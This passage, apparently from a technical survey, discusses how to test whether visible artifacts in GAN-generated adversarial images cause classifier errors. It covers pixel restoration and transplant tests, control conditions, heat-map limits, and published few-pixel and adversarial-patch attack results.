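Reznik and colleagues explain that robust training controls a classifier's answers only near natural images, and a generator can produce recognisable images elsewhere. This is also the main reply to the argument from certified robustness. But they acknowledge that their images don't necessarily look natural and that some are hard to describe. Their search could blend the two classes in BigGAN's input, which may have produced odd hybrids that would not be needed to fool a single classifier. People also had to pick one of two labels, so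 they might have chosen "lion" for a shape they would not otherwise have recognised. Researchers could find out how many of the images fool a robust classifier without a visible flaw by asking people to name the objects freely and rate how real the images look.

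## Testing an artifact by restoring pixels

The most direct way to find out whether an artifact fools the classifier is to replace the artifact's pixels with clean ones, leave the rest of the image alone, and run the classifier again, a method called pixel-level ablation.

Nobody seems to have published this test for adversarial images made by a GAN, although a study that used different terms would be easy to miss. In their "ablation study", Dunn and colleagues remove the finetuning rather than pixels. The closest experiments restore parts of perturbed photographs or cut a recurring mark out of ordinary ones.

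### The procedure

1. Take an image that fools the classifier, confirm with several people which digit it shows, and record its margin.
2. Ask people to mark the suspect pixels without seeing the classifier's output.
3. Choose a reference image that shows how those pixels might look without the artifact.
4. Copy the marked pixels from the reference into the image and record the new margin.
5. Ask people again which digit they see, and whether the image now looks real.
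6. Copy the artifact into other images that the classifier gets right, and record how much their margins rise.

Let M be 1 at the marked pixels and 0 everywhere else. Restoring an image x from a reference r gives x′ = (1 − M)x + Mr. Transplanting the artifact from x into another image y gives y′ = (1 − M)y + Mx.

People have to mark the artifact's pixels without seeing the classifier's output. Changing a few well-chosen pixels can often change the predicted class, so a researcher who tries different pixels until it changes may succeed even if the artifact has no effect on the prediction. It also helps to mark a one-pixel border around the artifact in case it has a faint edge.

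Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, removed and transplanted a real artifact in this way. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs, have a tag in one corner naming the picture's source. One classifier, which used an older method than neural networks, relied on this tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the "horse" answer, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

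The researchers also cut the tag out of pictures given to a neural network that was accurate on the same collection, and the network's output hardly changed. Only one of the two classifiers therefore depended on the tag.

### Choosing the reference image

For a finetuned generator, the reference image can come from the same generator before finetuning. Given the same noise and label, the earlier version should draw a similar digit without any flaws that finetuning added. Wang and colleagues' AT-GAN also provides such pairs, and they may match more closely because of its distance penalty. For Song and colleagues' search, the image made from the starting noise can serve as the reference.

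These paired images have two weaknesses. If finetuning has moved a stroke, copying pixels from the earlier image can leave a broken line. If the original generator also drew the blob, copying its pixels will not remove the blob. Researchers should look at each reference before using it.

The nearest training image is a poor substitute because it can differ from the generated digit in most of its pixels. A patch copied from it could easily contain part of another digit's stroke.

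Without a paired image, the researcher has to fill in the pixels some other way. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) uses a constant colour, random noise and blur. A generative model can also fill the gap to match its surroundings, which is called inpainting. The table compares the main choices for a white blob on a handwritten digit.

| Source of the new pixels | If the blob is on the background | If the blob touches a stroke |
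|---|---|---|
| Same noise before finetuning | Black, unless the original generator also drew the blob | A matching stroke, if finetuning has not moved it |
| Inpainting | Black, if the model works well | A plausible stroke, though perhaps the wrong one |
| Average of the surrounding pixels | Black | A grey patch |
| Blur | A faint smudge | A smudged stroke |

Blur is a poor choice for a bright blob because it spreads the brightness instead of removing it. If a blob has 12 pixels with a brightness of 0.9 on a black background, averaging over a 7-by-7 square that contains it leaves a brightness of 12 × 0.9 / 49, or about 0.22, and the classifier may still respond to that. For a blob on the background of a digit, black is a better replacement because real scans are black there.

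Inpainting is more useful for photographs, but *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) warns that such methods are often complex and can add new artifacts. The inpainting model also must not use the target classifier. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) describes a method that redraws a chosen region to change the classifier's answer. This helps find what would change the answer, but in a restoration test it could make the classifier right by drawing new evidence for the correct class, even if the artifact had no effect.

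A researcher can also repair the image inside the generator. *GAN Dissection* (2018) switches off 20 artifact-causing units and regenerates the flawed images. *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?* (2022) sets neurons linked to defects to zero. Both methods regenerate the whole image, so they may also change parts outside the artifact. Copying only the marked pixels from the repaired image into the original avoids this.

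The test is worth repeating with at least two references. If black, inpainted and paired pixels all lower the margin by a similar amount, the choice of reference probably doesn't explain the result.

### One digit, with invented numbers

Suppose a finetuned generator draws a 3 with a 12-pixel white blob beside it. The classifier labels the image as an 8, with a margin of +2. Before finetuning, the generator draws a clean 3 from the same noise, with a margin of −3. The two images differ in 150 of the 784 pixels, 12 in the blob and 138 elsewhere, mostly along the strokes.

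Finetuning has therefore raised the margin by 5. The table shows three possible ways to divide this increase between the blob and the other changes. All the numbers are invented, and the effects within the digit are additive.

| Test | The blob is enough by itself | The blob needs the other changes | The blob has almost no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with nothing restored | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
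| Margin with the 12-pixel blob restored | −1.5 | −0.8 | +1.9 |
| Average margin with 12 random changed pixels outside the blob restored | +1.9 | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| Margin with everything except the blob restored | +0.5 | −0.2 | −2.9 |
| Average rise in margin when the blob is transplanted | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.1 |

In the first two cases, restoring the blob corrects the classifier's answer. This supports either unavoidable artifacts or avoidable reliance, but no pixel test on this digit can distinguish between them. Restoring 12 random pixels barely changes the margin, so the correction depends on restoring the blob's pixels specifically. If restoring random pixels had also corrected the answer, the result would support none of the four hypotheses.

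In the third case, the classifier is still wrong after the blob is gone, which suggests that the blob is an ordinary defect or a side effect of finetuning. A side effect is more likely because the generator drew no blob from this noise before finetuning, although one pair of images is weak evidence. If people also judge the restored 3 to be realistic, that image disproves the hypothesis that artifacts are unavoidable for this classifier.

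Restoring everything except the blob shows how much effect the blob has on its own. A margin of +0.5 means that the blob alone fools the classifier, which again supports unavoidable artifacts or avoidable reliance. A margin of −0.2 means that the blob has a large effect but fools the classifier only with some of the other 138 changes, so the researcher should test those next. If they are invisible, the fooling depends partly on changes that nobody would have marked. A margin of −2.9 supports an ordinary defect or a side effect, because the other changes account for nearly all of the fooling.

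For the transplant, the researcher could paste the blob into 200 digits that the classifier gets right and that have empty background in that position, so that the blob doesn't cover a stroke. A large average rise in the margin supports unavoidable artifacts or avoidable reliance, and a rise near zero fits an ordinary defect or a side effect. As a control, the researcher can paste in the same 12 brightness values in a different arrangement. If this raises the margin just as much, the classifier probably responds to any bright patch in that place, regardless of its exact pattern.

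A failed transplant is weaker evidence than a successful one. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) write in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that attackers make adversarial changes for individual images and that these changes don't work on others.

Some attacks still work when moved to another image. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, trained square patches on one set of photographs and pasted them into another. The ordinary patches produced the intended wrong class in 93% to 100% of the new photographs, depending on the class. A generator that adds nearly the same blob to every digit may have learned a similar patch. If it adapts the blob to each digit, the blob is more likely to fail when pasted onto a different one.

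### Pixels that work together

A researcher can search for the smallest set of pixels that corrects the classifier's answer when restored, instead of starting from marks made by people. Trying every set is impossible because there are about 10²⁶ ways to choose 12 pixels from 784.

A greedy search takes far fewer runs of the classifier. It tries restoring each pixel on its own, keeps the one change that lowers the margin most, and repeats this until the margin drops below zero. Even if it had to restore the entire digit, it would need at most 307,720 runs.

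Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, used this kind of search to find out why a network gave one answer rather than another. They took a second image that got the other answer and copied cells from its feature maps into the first image's feature maps, one at a time, until the network changed its answer. A copied cell could move to a new position, whereas a restoration test would copy pixels, each from the same position in the reference.

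Goyal and colleagues also tried a faster approximation, which gave the same result as the full search for about 80% of a set of bird photographs. But both versions choose one change at a time, so their agreement doesn't show that either finds the smallest set.

A greedy search can miss pixels that substitute for each other, because restoring only one of them changes nothing. If the image has a margin of +1 and other pixels each lower it by 0.1 when restored, the search will restore eleven of those and miss the substitutes.

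The search also uses the classifier's output to choose pixels, so it can't replace marks made without that output. But the pixels it finds can be compared with the marks. In the digit above, the blob makes up 12 of the 150 changed pixels, so a random choice of eleven would include about one pixel from the blob. If nine of the eleven pixels found by the search are in the blob, that is good evidence that the blob matters.

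Restoring whole groups of pixels deals with many of these problems. For example, the researcher might divide the changes into the blob, the stray white pixels, the background speckle and the altered strokes. Four groups have only 16 combinations, so the researcher can easily test them all.

The combined effect of the groups may differ from the sum of their separate effects. In the invented example below, a blob and some speckle each have little effect alone but fool the classifier together.

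| Artifacts present | Margin |
|---|---|
| Neither | −1.0 |
| Blob only | −0.5 |
| Speckle only | −1.0 |
| Both | +2.0 |

Removing the blob from the complete image lowers the margin by 3, and removing the speckle lowers it by 2.5. These reductions add up to 5.5, although the two artifacts together raise the margin by only 3. Adding each artifact separately to the clean digit produces increases that total 0.5.

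Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the full effect fairly among the groups. A group's Shapley value is the average change in the margin from adding it, across every possible order of adding the groups. The blob raises the margin by 0.5 if it is added first and by 3 if it is added second, so its value is 1.75. The speckle's value is the average of 0 and 2.5, or 1.25. The two values add up to the full effect of 3. But Shapley values don't show whether removing a group would correct the answer, so the researcher still needs the table of margins.

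Wang, Lin and colleagues applied this idea to perturbed photographs in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021). They kept the perturbation in some pixels, set it to zero in the rest, and recorded the score of the attacker's chosen class minus the score of the correct class. This difference equals the margin whenever the chosen class is the strongest wrong class. Because the number of combinations doubles with every added pixel, they grouped pixels into 4-by-4 squares and estimated the Shapley values by sampling.

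They also measured how strongly a group of pixels interacts by calculating the Shapley value of the group as a single unit and subtracting the values of its individual members. This measure can miss strong interactions. For the blob and speckle, it gives 3 − (1.75 + 1.25) = 0, even though neither fools the classifier without the other. A simpler measure is the effect of adding both minus the effects of adding each alone, which gives 3 − 0.5 − 0 = 2.5.

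Wang, Lin and colleagues used their measure to divide each perturbation into components that did not match anything a person would recognise. In a photograph of a girl, one component covered the neck, the hair and other unrelated areas. This is a reason to be careful with artifacts marked by people, because a visible blob may be only part of what the classifier responds to. The rest could be in pixels that look normal.

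Where the components fell also depended on how the network was trained. In networks trained to resist perturbations, 79% to 90% of the components were mainly on the object, compared with 56% to 69% in ordinary networks. If the same is true of generated digits, a blob in the background is less likely to be what fools a robust classifier. But these were small perturbations of photographs, so the pattern may not hold for generated digits.

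### When the replacement itself changes the answer

The main objection to the test is that replacing pixels can make an image unnatural, which might itself change the classifier's answer. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out 16-by-16-pixel squares in photographs and running ResNet-50 on the results. In one example, the network stopped recognising a flatworm whichever squares they removed. It gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle" instead, seemingly in response to the pattern of black squares.

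Across many photographs, the network's answers often changed even when the researchers removed the least important squares first. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, the answers were mostly unrelated to what the photograph showed. Removing the regions that a common explanation method had marked as important changed the answers about as quickly as removing random regions did. Without the comparison with random regions, a researcher could have taken the changed answers as proof that the chosen regions mattered.

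Filling the gap with a neutral colour may not remove the information. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that replacing pixels with their mean value can leave the shape of the gap visible. A plain area can even suggest a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their neural network treated the plain blue padding at the edges of some pictures as a sign of an aeroplane.

Another danger is that almost any disturbance to an adversarial image may restore the right answer. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) replaced randomly chosen pixels with others from nearby. Changing as many as 1% of the pixels did not alter the network's answer for a clean photograph. But the same change corrected the answer for many adversarial photographs, even though it did not target the pixels that mattered.

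Restoring a blob could correct the classifier's answer in the same way, by disturbing a fragile pattern elsewhere in the image. If so, restoring or disturbing the same number of random pixels should often correct it too, so the test needs that control. Since the blob's pixels are all in one place, the researcher should also try random patches of the same shape.

If a blob is on the black background of a digit and the rest of the digit is normal, replacing the blob with black leaves an image that could be a normal scan, so the objection has little force. The objection is much stronger when the artifact covers part of a stroke or a large area of a photograph. In that case, the researcher can make similar replacements in several hundred real images and count how often the classifier's answer changes.

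The scores for the other classes are also informative. If restoring the blob's pixels changes the classifier's answer from "8" to "5" while the image still clearly shows a 3, the blob was supporting "8", but the replacement may have caused a new mistake.

Letting an algorithm choose the pixels makes the problem worse. Fong and Vedaldi searched for the smallest mask such that blurring or replacing the pixels under it would stop a network from recognising an object. They expected the mask to cover the object, but for a photograph of a cup, the mask had intricate swirls along the rim. In another photograph, it added sharp shapes to the sky instead of deleting a pole. In effect, the mask had added a new adversarial pattern to the image.

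They changed the method in three ways to prevent this. They shifted the mask by a few pixels at random during the search, so that the result couldn't depend on the mask's exact position. They penalised sharp differences between neighbouring parts of the mask. They built the mask from a coarse 28-by-28 grid, enlarged to fit the photograph. They preferred blur to noise or a constant colour, because blur creates fewer sharp edges.

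The same precautions apply to artifacts in digits. A compact mask with a simple outline is unlikely to form an adversarial pattern by accident. The researcher can make the mask slightly larger and move it by one pixel. If the classifier's answer becomes correct only with one exact mask, the mask itself may be responsible. These digits are 28 by 28 pixels, so a coarse grid would have to be much smaller than that.

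Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, illustrate the problem using a classifier that separates red and blue points by two features. The training points determine the boundary's position between the two groups, but elsewhere its position depends partly on chance. Setting one feature to zero moves the points into an area with no training data, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. That feature then looks essential, even though the other may contain enough information to classify every point.

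Their method, DoRaR, gives the classifier only complete images. A selector network chooses some pixels, and a generative model rebuilds a full image from them. A second model rebuilds an image from the remaining pixels. The original classifier then labels both images. The selector's loss falls when the image rebuilt from the chosen pixels gets the original answer and the other image doesn't.

Rebuilding the image is a good way to test artifacts, but this version has a weakness. The two generative models are rewarded for producing images that get the classifier's original answer, which is "8" for an adversarial 3. A model trained this way could learn to add its own adversarial pattern, and the rebuilt image would then fool the classifier even without the blob. A safer choice is a model trained only to complete real digits, with no access to the classifier.

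Retraining the classifier on images with gaps would make it less sensitive to the gaps, as Jain and colleagues found with ResNet-50. But it would produce a different classifier from the one the generator was trained to fool. Qin and colleagues describe another problem with methods that train a pixel selector and a new classifier together. In one test, the new classifier reached 72% accuracy from a single pixel in an irrelevant part of the image, because the selector had learned to encode the label in the pixel's position.

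Another solution works only for vision transformers, which divide an image into squares and process them as separate units. Jain and colleagues left out squares instead of painting them black, and the network mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one. This method suits large artifacts in photographs better than a 12-pixel blob, since leaving out a whole square also removes the normal pixels around the blob.

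Sridhar and colleagues correct the classifier's output scores without changing the image or the classifier. They replace the list of scores z with Wz + b, and train W and b so that the answer for a partly covered image matches the answer for the complete one. For ten digits, W and b contain only 110 numbers in total. They recommend a separate correction for each proportion of covered pixels, because the bias usually changes with the amount covered.

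In a restoration test, the researcher would have to fit this correction on real digits, because fitting it on adversarial ones would train it to restore the wrong answer. Even when fitted on real digits, the correction would not give the margin of the classifier that the attack fooled. It is more useful as a check, because if it barely changes the result, the replacement itself probably had little effect.

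### Why heat maps are not enough

A heat map shows which parts of an image seem to have influenced a classifier's answer. One popular method, Grad-CAM, takes the feature maps from a late layer of the network, weights each by how strongly the chosen class's score depends on it, adds them up, and keeps the positive values. This takes a single calculation, but finding a bright spot on the blob is not a substitute for restoring the pixels.

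Subramanya and colleagues showed that a heat map can miss the cause of a classifier's mistake. They pasted a 64-by-64-pixel patch into the corner of each photograph and left everything else unchanged, so they knew the patch caused the wrong answer. They then trained some patches with a penalty for heat in the patch area. The table gives the results for 50,000 photographs.

| Type of patch | Attacker gets the chosen wrong answer | Heat inside the patch |
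|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.98% | 76% |
| Trained to avoid the heat map | 78% | 7% |

The patch covers about 8% of the image, so an even heat map would have 8% of its heat there. The specially trained patches received slightly less than that, even though they caused the mistakes.

This is also relevant to ordinary artifacts, because heat maps largely missed some patches that were trained only to fool a classifier. One patch made a network classify 92.6% of new photographs as "bus", yet none of the heat fell on it. Another made the network classify photographs as "plant" 98.7% of the time and received only 1.1% of the heat.

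The researchers also tried a simple form of ablation, in which they slid a small black box across the image and recorded how much the score fell at each position. Patches trained to avoid Grad-CAM partly avoided this method too, with 32% of the heat inside the patch, compared with 80% for ordinary patches. This is probably because a small box covers only part of the patch, and the rest may still fool the network.

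Replacing the entire patch with the original pixels doesn't have this weakness. It restores the original photograph, so the classifier returns its original answer, whatever the heat map shows. For a generated digit, we are less sure what the clean pixels should be, but the same reasoning favours restoring a whole artifact over sliding a box across it.

Heat maps are still useful for suggesting what to test. A heat map led Lapuschkin and colleagues to notice the source tags on the horse pictures, and they confirmed the tags' effect by cutting and pasting them. A researcher who finds an artifact this way should test it on new images, since the classifier's output influenced the choice of pixels.

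### Restoring the whole image at once

Other methods clean the entire image, so nothing has to be marked first. One is to project the image onto those a separate generator can produce, by searching for the noise input that gives the closest match. The classifier is then run on the match instead of the original. If the generator was trained on real digits and rarely produces blobs, the closest match will probably be a similar digit without one. A diffusion model can do something similar by adding random noise to the image and then removing it step by step.

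If the classifier labels the cleaned image correctly, something in the original image was fooling it. But the projection may have removed the blob, straightened a stroke and erased a faint pattern together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. In *Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017), random noise as strong as the adversarial noise barely affected how two generative models reconstructed digits. Reconstruction can therefore remove speckle that doesn't affect the classifier along with speckle that does.

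The result also depends on which generator is used for the projection. Song and colleagues' search finds images that an ordinary generator can already make, so projecting one of them onto the same generator could return the same image, including the blob. Images from a finetuned generator need to be projected onto one that has not been finetuned against the classifier. In either case, the closest match might be a different digit, so people have to label it again.

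Cleaning can also damage ordinary images. *Enhancing Transformation-based Defenses using a Distribution Classifier* (2019) notes that transforming images before classification tends to raise accuracy on adversarial images but lower it on clean ones. A researcher should therefore run some ordinary digits through the same process and check how often the classifier's answers change.

A projected image can still serve as the reference for a pixel test. Copying only the blob's pixels from it into the original image leaves the strokes and any faint pattern unchanged, so any change in the classifier's margin comes from those pixels alone.

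## How easily a few pixels change a classifier's answer

A restoration test is informative only if other edits of the same size usually don't change the classifier's answer. How often a small edit changes it depends mostly on how the pixels are chosen. A search guided by the classifier's output can fool most ordinary classifiers by changing a handful of pixels, while a random edit of the same size rarely fools them.

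### Changing a single pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, tried to fool classifiers by changing the colour of one pixel in a photograph. Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Their search needs only the probabilities that the classifier outputs. It starts with 400 candidate changes, each with a position and a colour, and repeatedly combines them into new candidates. A new candidate replaces an old one if it works better. Finding a successful change took an average of 12,400 to 25,600 runs of the classifier, depending on the network.

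The search fooled three networks on 22.6%, 31.4% and 35.2% of the photographs they had classified correctly. The paper also reports success rates of 64% to 73% on a noisier version of the collection, but those tests included photographs that the networks had already misclassified. On ImageNet, where the search had more than 51,000 pixels to choose from, it fooled AlexNet, an early photograph classifier, on 16% of 150 photographs.

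For comparison, Su and colleagues made 100 random one-pixel changes to each of the noisier photographs. At least one change altered the answer for 49.7%, 41.7% and 15.6% of the photographs on the three networks. These rates are high partly because they count a success in any of 100 attempts, whereas restoring an artifact is a single attempt.

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, measured the effect of moving each successful one-pixel change. They tried the change once at a random position in the same photograph, then once at one of the eight positions next to the original.

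| Change | Success against LeNet | Success against ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel found by the search | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change at a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

The last two rows include only photographs on which the search succeeded. If random changes almost never work on the others, a random one-pixel change would fool ResNet on about 1% of all photographs and LeNet on about 3%.

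Neighbouring pixels work much better than random ones because the early layers of these networks calculate each value from a small square of adjacent pixels. Pixels beside an artifact may therefore have a similar effect to the artifact itself, so the random control pixels in a restoration test should be well away from it.

Changing a pixel can also have a large effect without changing the classifier's answer. In one of Vargas and Su's examples, it cut the network's confidence from 99% to 52%.

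### Several pixels, and newer classifiers

Attacks become much more effective when they can change several pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes an attack that starts with a fixed number of random pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. It chooses which swaps to try using the gradient, which estimates how tiny changes to each pixel would affect the margin, and keeps a swap only if running the classifier confirms that it helps. The table shows how many photographs each kind of classifier still labelled correctly after up to 10,000 steps.

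| Classifier | Pixels changed | Still correct |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 of 1,024 | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 10 of 1,024 | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, nine networks trained to resist small perturbations | 20 of 1,024 | 3.1–11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, two networks trained to resist few-pixel attacks | 20 of 1,024 | 34.8% and 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 of 50,176 | 3.3% |
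| ImageNet, three convolutional networks trained to resist small perturbations | 50 of 50,176 | 4.0–7.7% |
| ImageNet, one transformer trained to resist small perturbations | 50 of 50,176 | 26.4% |

These percentages include photographs that the classifier misclassified before any attack. This matters most for ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 gets about a quarter of photographs wrong without an attack. Still, changing 0.1% of the pixels fooled it on nearly all the rest.

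Standard robust training gives limited protection here because it prepares a network for slight changes to many pixels rather than drastic changes to a few. Training against few-pixel attacks works better. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) tested this on CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size in 100 classes. One network trained this way labelled 63.8% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 55.3% when a combination of strong attacks could change ten pixels.

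A network like that would suit a restoration test, because if even a search for the ten most damaging pixels seldom changes its answer, restoring a ten-pixel blob is unlikely to change it by accident. But its answer might be less stable on an image that already fools it.

There is little evidence about the newest kinds of classifier. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies, most of which used older convolutional networks and small, simple collections of images. Almost none gave standardised results for vision transformers or for models such as CLIP, which learn from images and text together. The transformer in the table was harder to fool by changing a few pixels than the robust convolutional networks were, but one model is too few to tell whether this is true of transformers in general.

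The rates also depend on the classes involved. Su and colleagues could often change a classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog" but hardly ever to "automobile". A researcher studying 3s that a classifier labels as 8s should measure the effect of random edits on those images, since a rate averaged over all digits could be misleading.

### Pixels that a search finds and pixels that look wrong

If a few-pixel attack succeeds on nearly every photograph, then nearly every photograph has some small set of pixels that can change the classifier's answer. Pixels chosen for a reason other than fooling the classifier might not change it.

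*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes a simple model that compares picking pixels at random with searching for them step by step. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 can help fool the classifier, and an attack must change at least ten of those 50. If the attacker picks 20 pixels at random, the chance of success is no more than about one in 70 million. A search that swaps one random pixel at a time, and keeps each swap that helps, succeeds after about 300 steps on average.

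A search for the best pixels to restore has a similar advantage. It has less freedom than an attack because it can only set each pixel to its value in the reference image, so the attack figures probably overstate how often it would succeed. But its success would still provide little evidence about a blob, unlike a correction from restoring pixels that people marked without seeing the classifier's output.

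The right control for restoring a blob is to restore the same number of altered pixels, chosen at random, elsewhere in the same image. Suppose restoring the blob corrects the classifier on 60% of a generator's fooling digits. If restoring the other pixels corrects it on 5%, the blobs probably matter in more than half of the digits. If restoring them corrects it on 55%, the classifier's answers change so easily that the test provides almost no evidence about the blobs.

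Prakash and colleagues found that random edits can correct many adversarial images without affecting clean ones. This comparison therefore can't use ordinary images, because the rate at which random edits change the classifier's answer on clean digits could make a restored blob look far more important than it is.

One likely reason is that many adversarial images only just fool the classifier. Song and colleagues' search, for example, stopped as soon as the classifier gave a wrong answer, which may have left many of its digits with margins barely above zero. If random edits typically move the margin by 0.3, they will often restore the correct answer for a digit with a margin of 0.1, but almost never for one with a margin of 3. Restoration tests are therefore more informative on images that fool the classifier by a wide margin.

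### Visible patches that fool a classifier

Artifacts such as blobs are usually larger than a few pixels, and several experiments show that changing a small visible region can be enough to fool a classifier. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) pasted a 42-by-42-pixel square of coloured noise near the corner of 299-by-299-pixel photographs. The square covered about 2% of the image and none of the main object. They adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the score of a chosen wrong class and lower the score of whichever class currently scored highest.

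The first squares were each designed for one photograph and one position, and the noise could go outside the normal range of pixel values. In about three quarters of cases, the classifier gave the chosen wrong answer with at least 90% confidence. But shifting the square by one pixel restored the original answer. The square also failed on other photographs unless a border from the original photograph was moved with it.

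Karmon and colleagues then trained each square on 100 photographs, using a random photograph and position at every step. Even with normal pixel values, these squares produced the chosen wrong answer in 74.1% of attempts on new photographs. Success varied greatly between classes. Squares designed for "baseball" usually gave that class a score above 0.9, while those for "volcano" mostly scored below 0.4. Many of the squares resembled miniature versions of the chosen class, with recognisable fur or eyes.

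The researchers also tested whether gradients could be used to identify the noise as the cause. They followed the gradient to adjust whole photographs until the classifier no longer gave the wrong answer, then found the 42-by-42 square with the largest adjustments. When they chose the square by its largest single adjustment, it overlapped the noise less than 1% of the time. When they chose it by total adjustment, it overlapped 5.2% to 5.4% of the time for noise limited to normal pixel values, and less than 0.2% for noise without that limit. A square placed at random would overlap a square of noise in the corner about 2.7% of the time, so the gradients were almost useless for locating the noise.

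The noise still had an effect, since pasting it in changed the answer. A gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes, but replacing a patch of pixels is a large change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that gradients can predict the effects of large changes very badly. On five ImageNet classifiers, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing one pixel as far as possible was between −0.21 and 0.04.

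In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) adjusted the numbers inside the generator of a trained GAN, BigGAN, until it produced a patch that covered a sixteenth of the photograph and made the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. They also rewarded patches for looking realistic and for not resembling the chosen class. Patches designed directly from pixels, without the generator or these extra rewards, were the least effective of the seven kinds they compared, so using a generator doesn't have to weaken the attack.

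The patches sometimes revealed what the classifier was responding to. One patch that made a network label bees as flies contained coloured circles. To test whether the circles mattered, the researchers pasted a picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network's answer changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence. The traffic light is unlikely to share any hidden pixel pattern with the patch, so the result supports the suspicion that the network was responding to the circles.

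Most pasted images have no such effect. When Casper and colleagues used shrunken photographs of the chosen class as patches, the classifier's average confidence in that class was 0.24%. It was 31% when they printed the ten best of 100 generated patches and photographed them beside real objects.

Visible marks can also mislead newer models that combine vision and language. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, collected about 87,000 logos and pieces of text from a large set of web images. They call these marks "artifacts", but the marks are real graphics, not generator flaws. They pasted each mark into a small sample of photographs, kept the ones that most often produced a chosen wrong answer, and looked for the best position. For example, red and white logos made models more likely to answer "Japan", and the misspelling "senors"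 made them more likely to label a person a senior.

The best marks succeeded up to 90% of the time on new photographs, and combinations of text and logos reached nearly 100% in some cases. Success declined as the marks became smaller or more transparent, though text remained the most effective. This is some evidence that conspicuous marks can have more effect than faint ones, at least in models that have learned to read text in images.

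A pasted logo might change the model's answer just by hiding something important. To control for this, Qraitem and colleagues covered the same area with a plain mask and counted only photographs that the model still labelled correctly with the mask in place. This control would also suit transplanted artifacts.

### Separating a patch's content from the effect of pasting it

In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) tested squares from real photographs that had not been altered to fool a classifier. They used a ResNet-50 to classify street scenes by whether they contained a car. To find promising squares, they trained a second network, BagNet, which scores each 17-by-17-pixel square separately and averages the scores. They selected squares that scored in the top 1% for "car" but showed no part of a car, such as squares showing trash cans or a curb.

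They pasted each square into 198 positions in the photograph it came from, one at a time, and counted how often the ResNet-50 wrongly changed its answer to "car". They repeated this with random squares that contained no car, and with two altered versions of the selected squares, one filled with the square's average colour and the other with its pixels shuffled.

| Pasted square | Average number of successful positions out of 198 | Success rate |
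|---|---|---|
| Selected for its high "car" score | 20.59 | 10.4% |
| Random square without a car | 11.86 | 6.0% |
| Selected square, filled with its average colour | 7.98 | 4.0% |
| Selected square, with its pixels shuffled | 5.27 | 2.7% |

The other three rows show that the trash cans and curbs do not account for all of the 10.4%. Pasting even a shuffled square changed the answer 2.7% of the time, probably because of its colours and the sharp edges where it met the rest of the photograph. Random squares changed the answer more than half as often as the selected ones, so much of the effect did not depend on choosing squares that BagNet associated with cars.

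A test that transplants a blob needs two controls, one that shuffles the blob's pixels and one that averages them. Averaging also removes the variation in brightness, which shuffling keeps. Even if both altered versions raise the margin as much as the original, the blob could still cause the mistake, because its average brightness is part of the artifact.

The position of the squares also mattered. Squares near the bottom of the photograph, where cars usually appear, often changed the answer, especially when they were in the oncoming lane. Squares above street level had almost no effect. The effect of a blob in a digit could similarly depend on its position.

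### From pasted patches to GAN artifacts

These experiments show that a small visible region can be enough to fool a classifier. A blob in a generated image could plausibly do the same, but the experiments give little reason to think that blobs usually do.

Karmon and colleagues confined the attack to one square, so only changes inside that square could fool the classifier. A generator that draws the whole image can bend strokes, change the background or spread a faint pattern over every pixel. It isn't forced to draw a blob, though training might still lead it to, as Dunn and colleagues suggest.

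The researchers also chose patches for their effect on the classifier. Qraitem and colleagues kept the most effective marks from tens of thousands, and Casper and colleagues printed only their ten best patches. Nobody has selected an artifact in this way if it is just a defect of GAN training, so it is better compared with patches that nobody optimised, such as Casper and colleagues' shrunken photographs or Rosenzweig and colleagues' random squares. Those patches worked far less often than the best attacks. Searching a generator's outputs for fooling images is an intermediate case, because the search may favour images whose accidental flaws affect the classifier.

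### Pixels that keep an answer in place

Small regions can also support a classifier's answer even when people see nothing in them related to it. BagNet combines information from separate squares only by averaging their scores, so it can't recognise the overall shape of a car. It still labelled 97.0% of the street scenes correctly, compared with 97.5% for the ResNet-50, and some of its strongest evidence for "car" came from squares with no car in them. In Kelly and Chockler's photograph of a ladybug, a few pixels were also enough for the network's answer, although those pixels came from a real ladybug.

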